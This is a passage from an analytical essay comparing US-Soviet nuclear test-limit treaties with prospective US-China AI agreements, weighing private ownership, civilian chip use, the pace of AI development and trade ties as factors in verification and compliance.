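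Whether a government keeps an agreement seems to depend more on how well others can detect a breach than on whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. The Soviet case suggests this most strongly because the government stayed the same while its behaviour varied from treaty to treaty. The evidence does not support refusing all agreements with autocracies, or trusting democracies to keep theirs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

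The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and the laboratories that developed them, so Reagan and Gorbachev could order their scientists to meet. In the United States and China, private companies build most frontier AI, and they have shareholders, trade secrets and foreign customers. The US government would probably need a new law before it could make an American company admit Chinese inspectors. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but inspections would still expose their secrets to competitors.

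Civilian uses also complicate agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a small version of this problem because both used nuclear explosions for engineering work such as excavation. In 1976 they signed a second treaty that applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions, so that neither could disguise a weapons test as a construction project. This was acceptable because hardly anyone needed nuclear explosions for civilian work. A similar limit on large chip clusters would affect businesses, hospitals and scientists.

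AI also changes faster than diplomats work. The threshold treaty took sixteen years to come into force, but its limit still meant the same thing by then. Developers replace their best AI models within months, so an agreement that took even two years to negotiate might describe systems that nobody builds any more. Negotiators could write rules that experts update regularly, but they would then have to trust those experts.

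The last difference, trade, may favour agreement. American trade with the Soviet Union was worth only a few billion dollars a year in the 1980s, while trade in goods with China was worth about $580 billion in 2024. China would have much more to lose if it were caught cheating, which means a larger L in the formula and less need for perfect inspection. *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation* (Mazumder 2017) also argues that autocracies start fewer military disputes as they become more central to the network of trade agreements. But trade gives each government more ways to hurt the other over unrelated quarrels. Punishing a violation by cutting trade would also hurt the country that imposed the punishment, and a government that expects its rival to value business above enforcement may decide that L is small.
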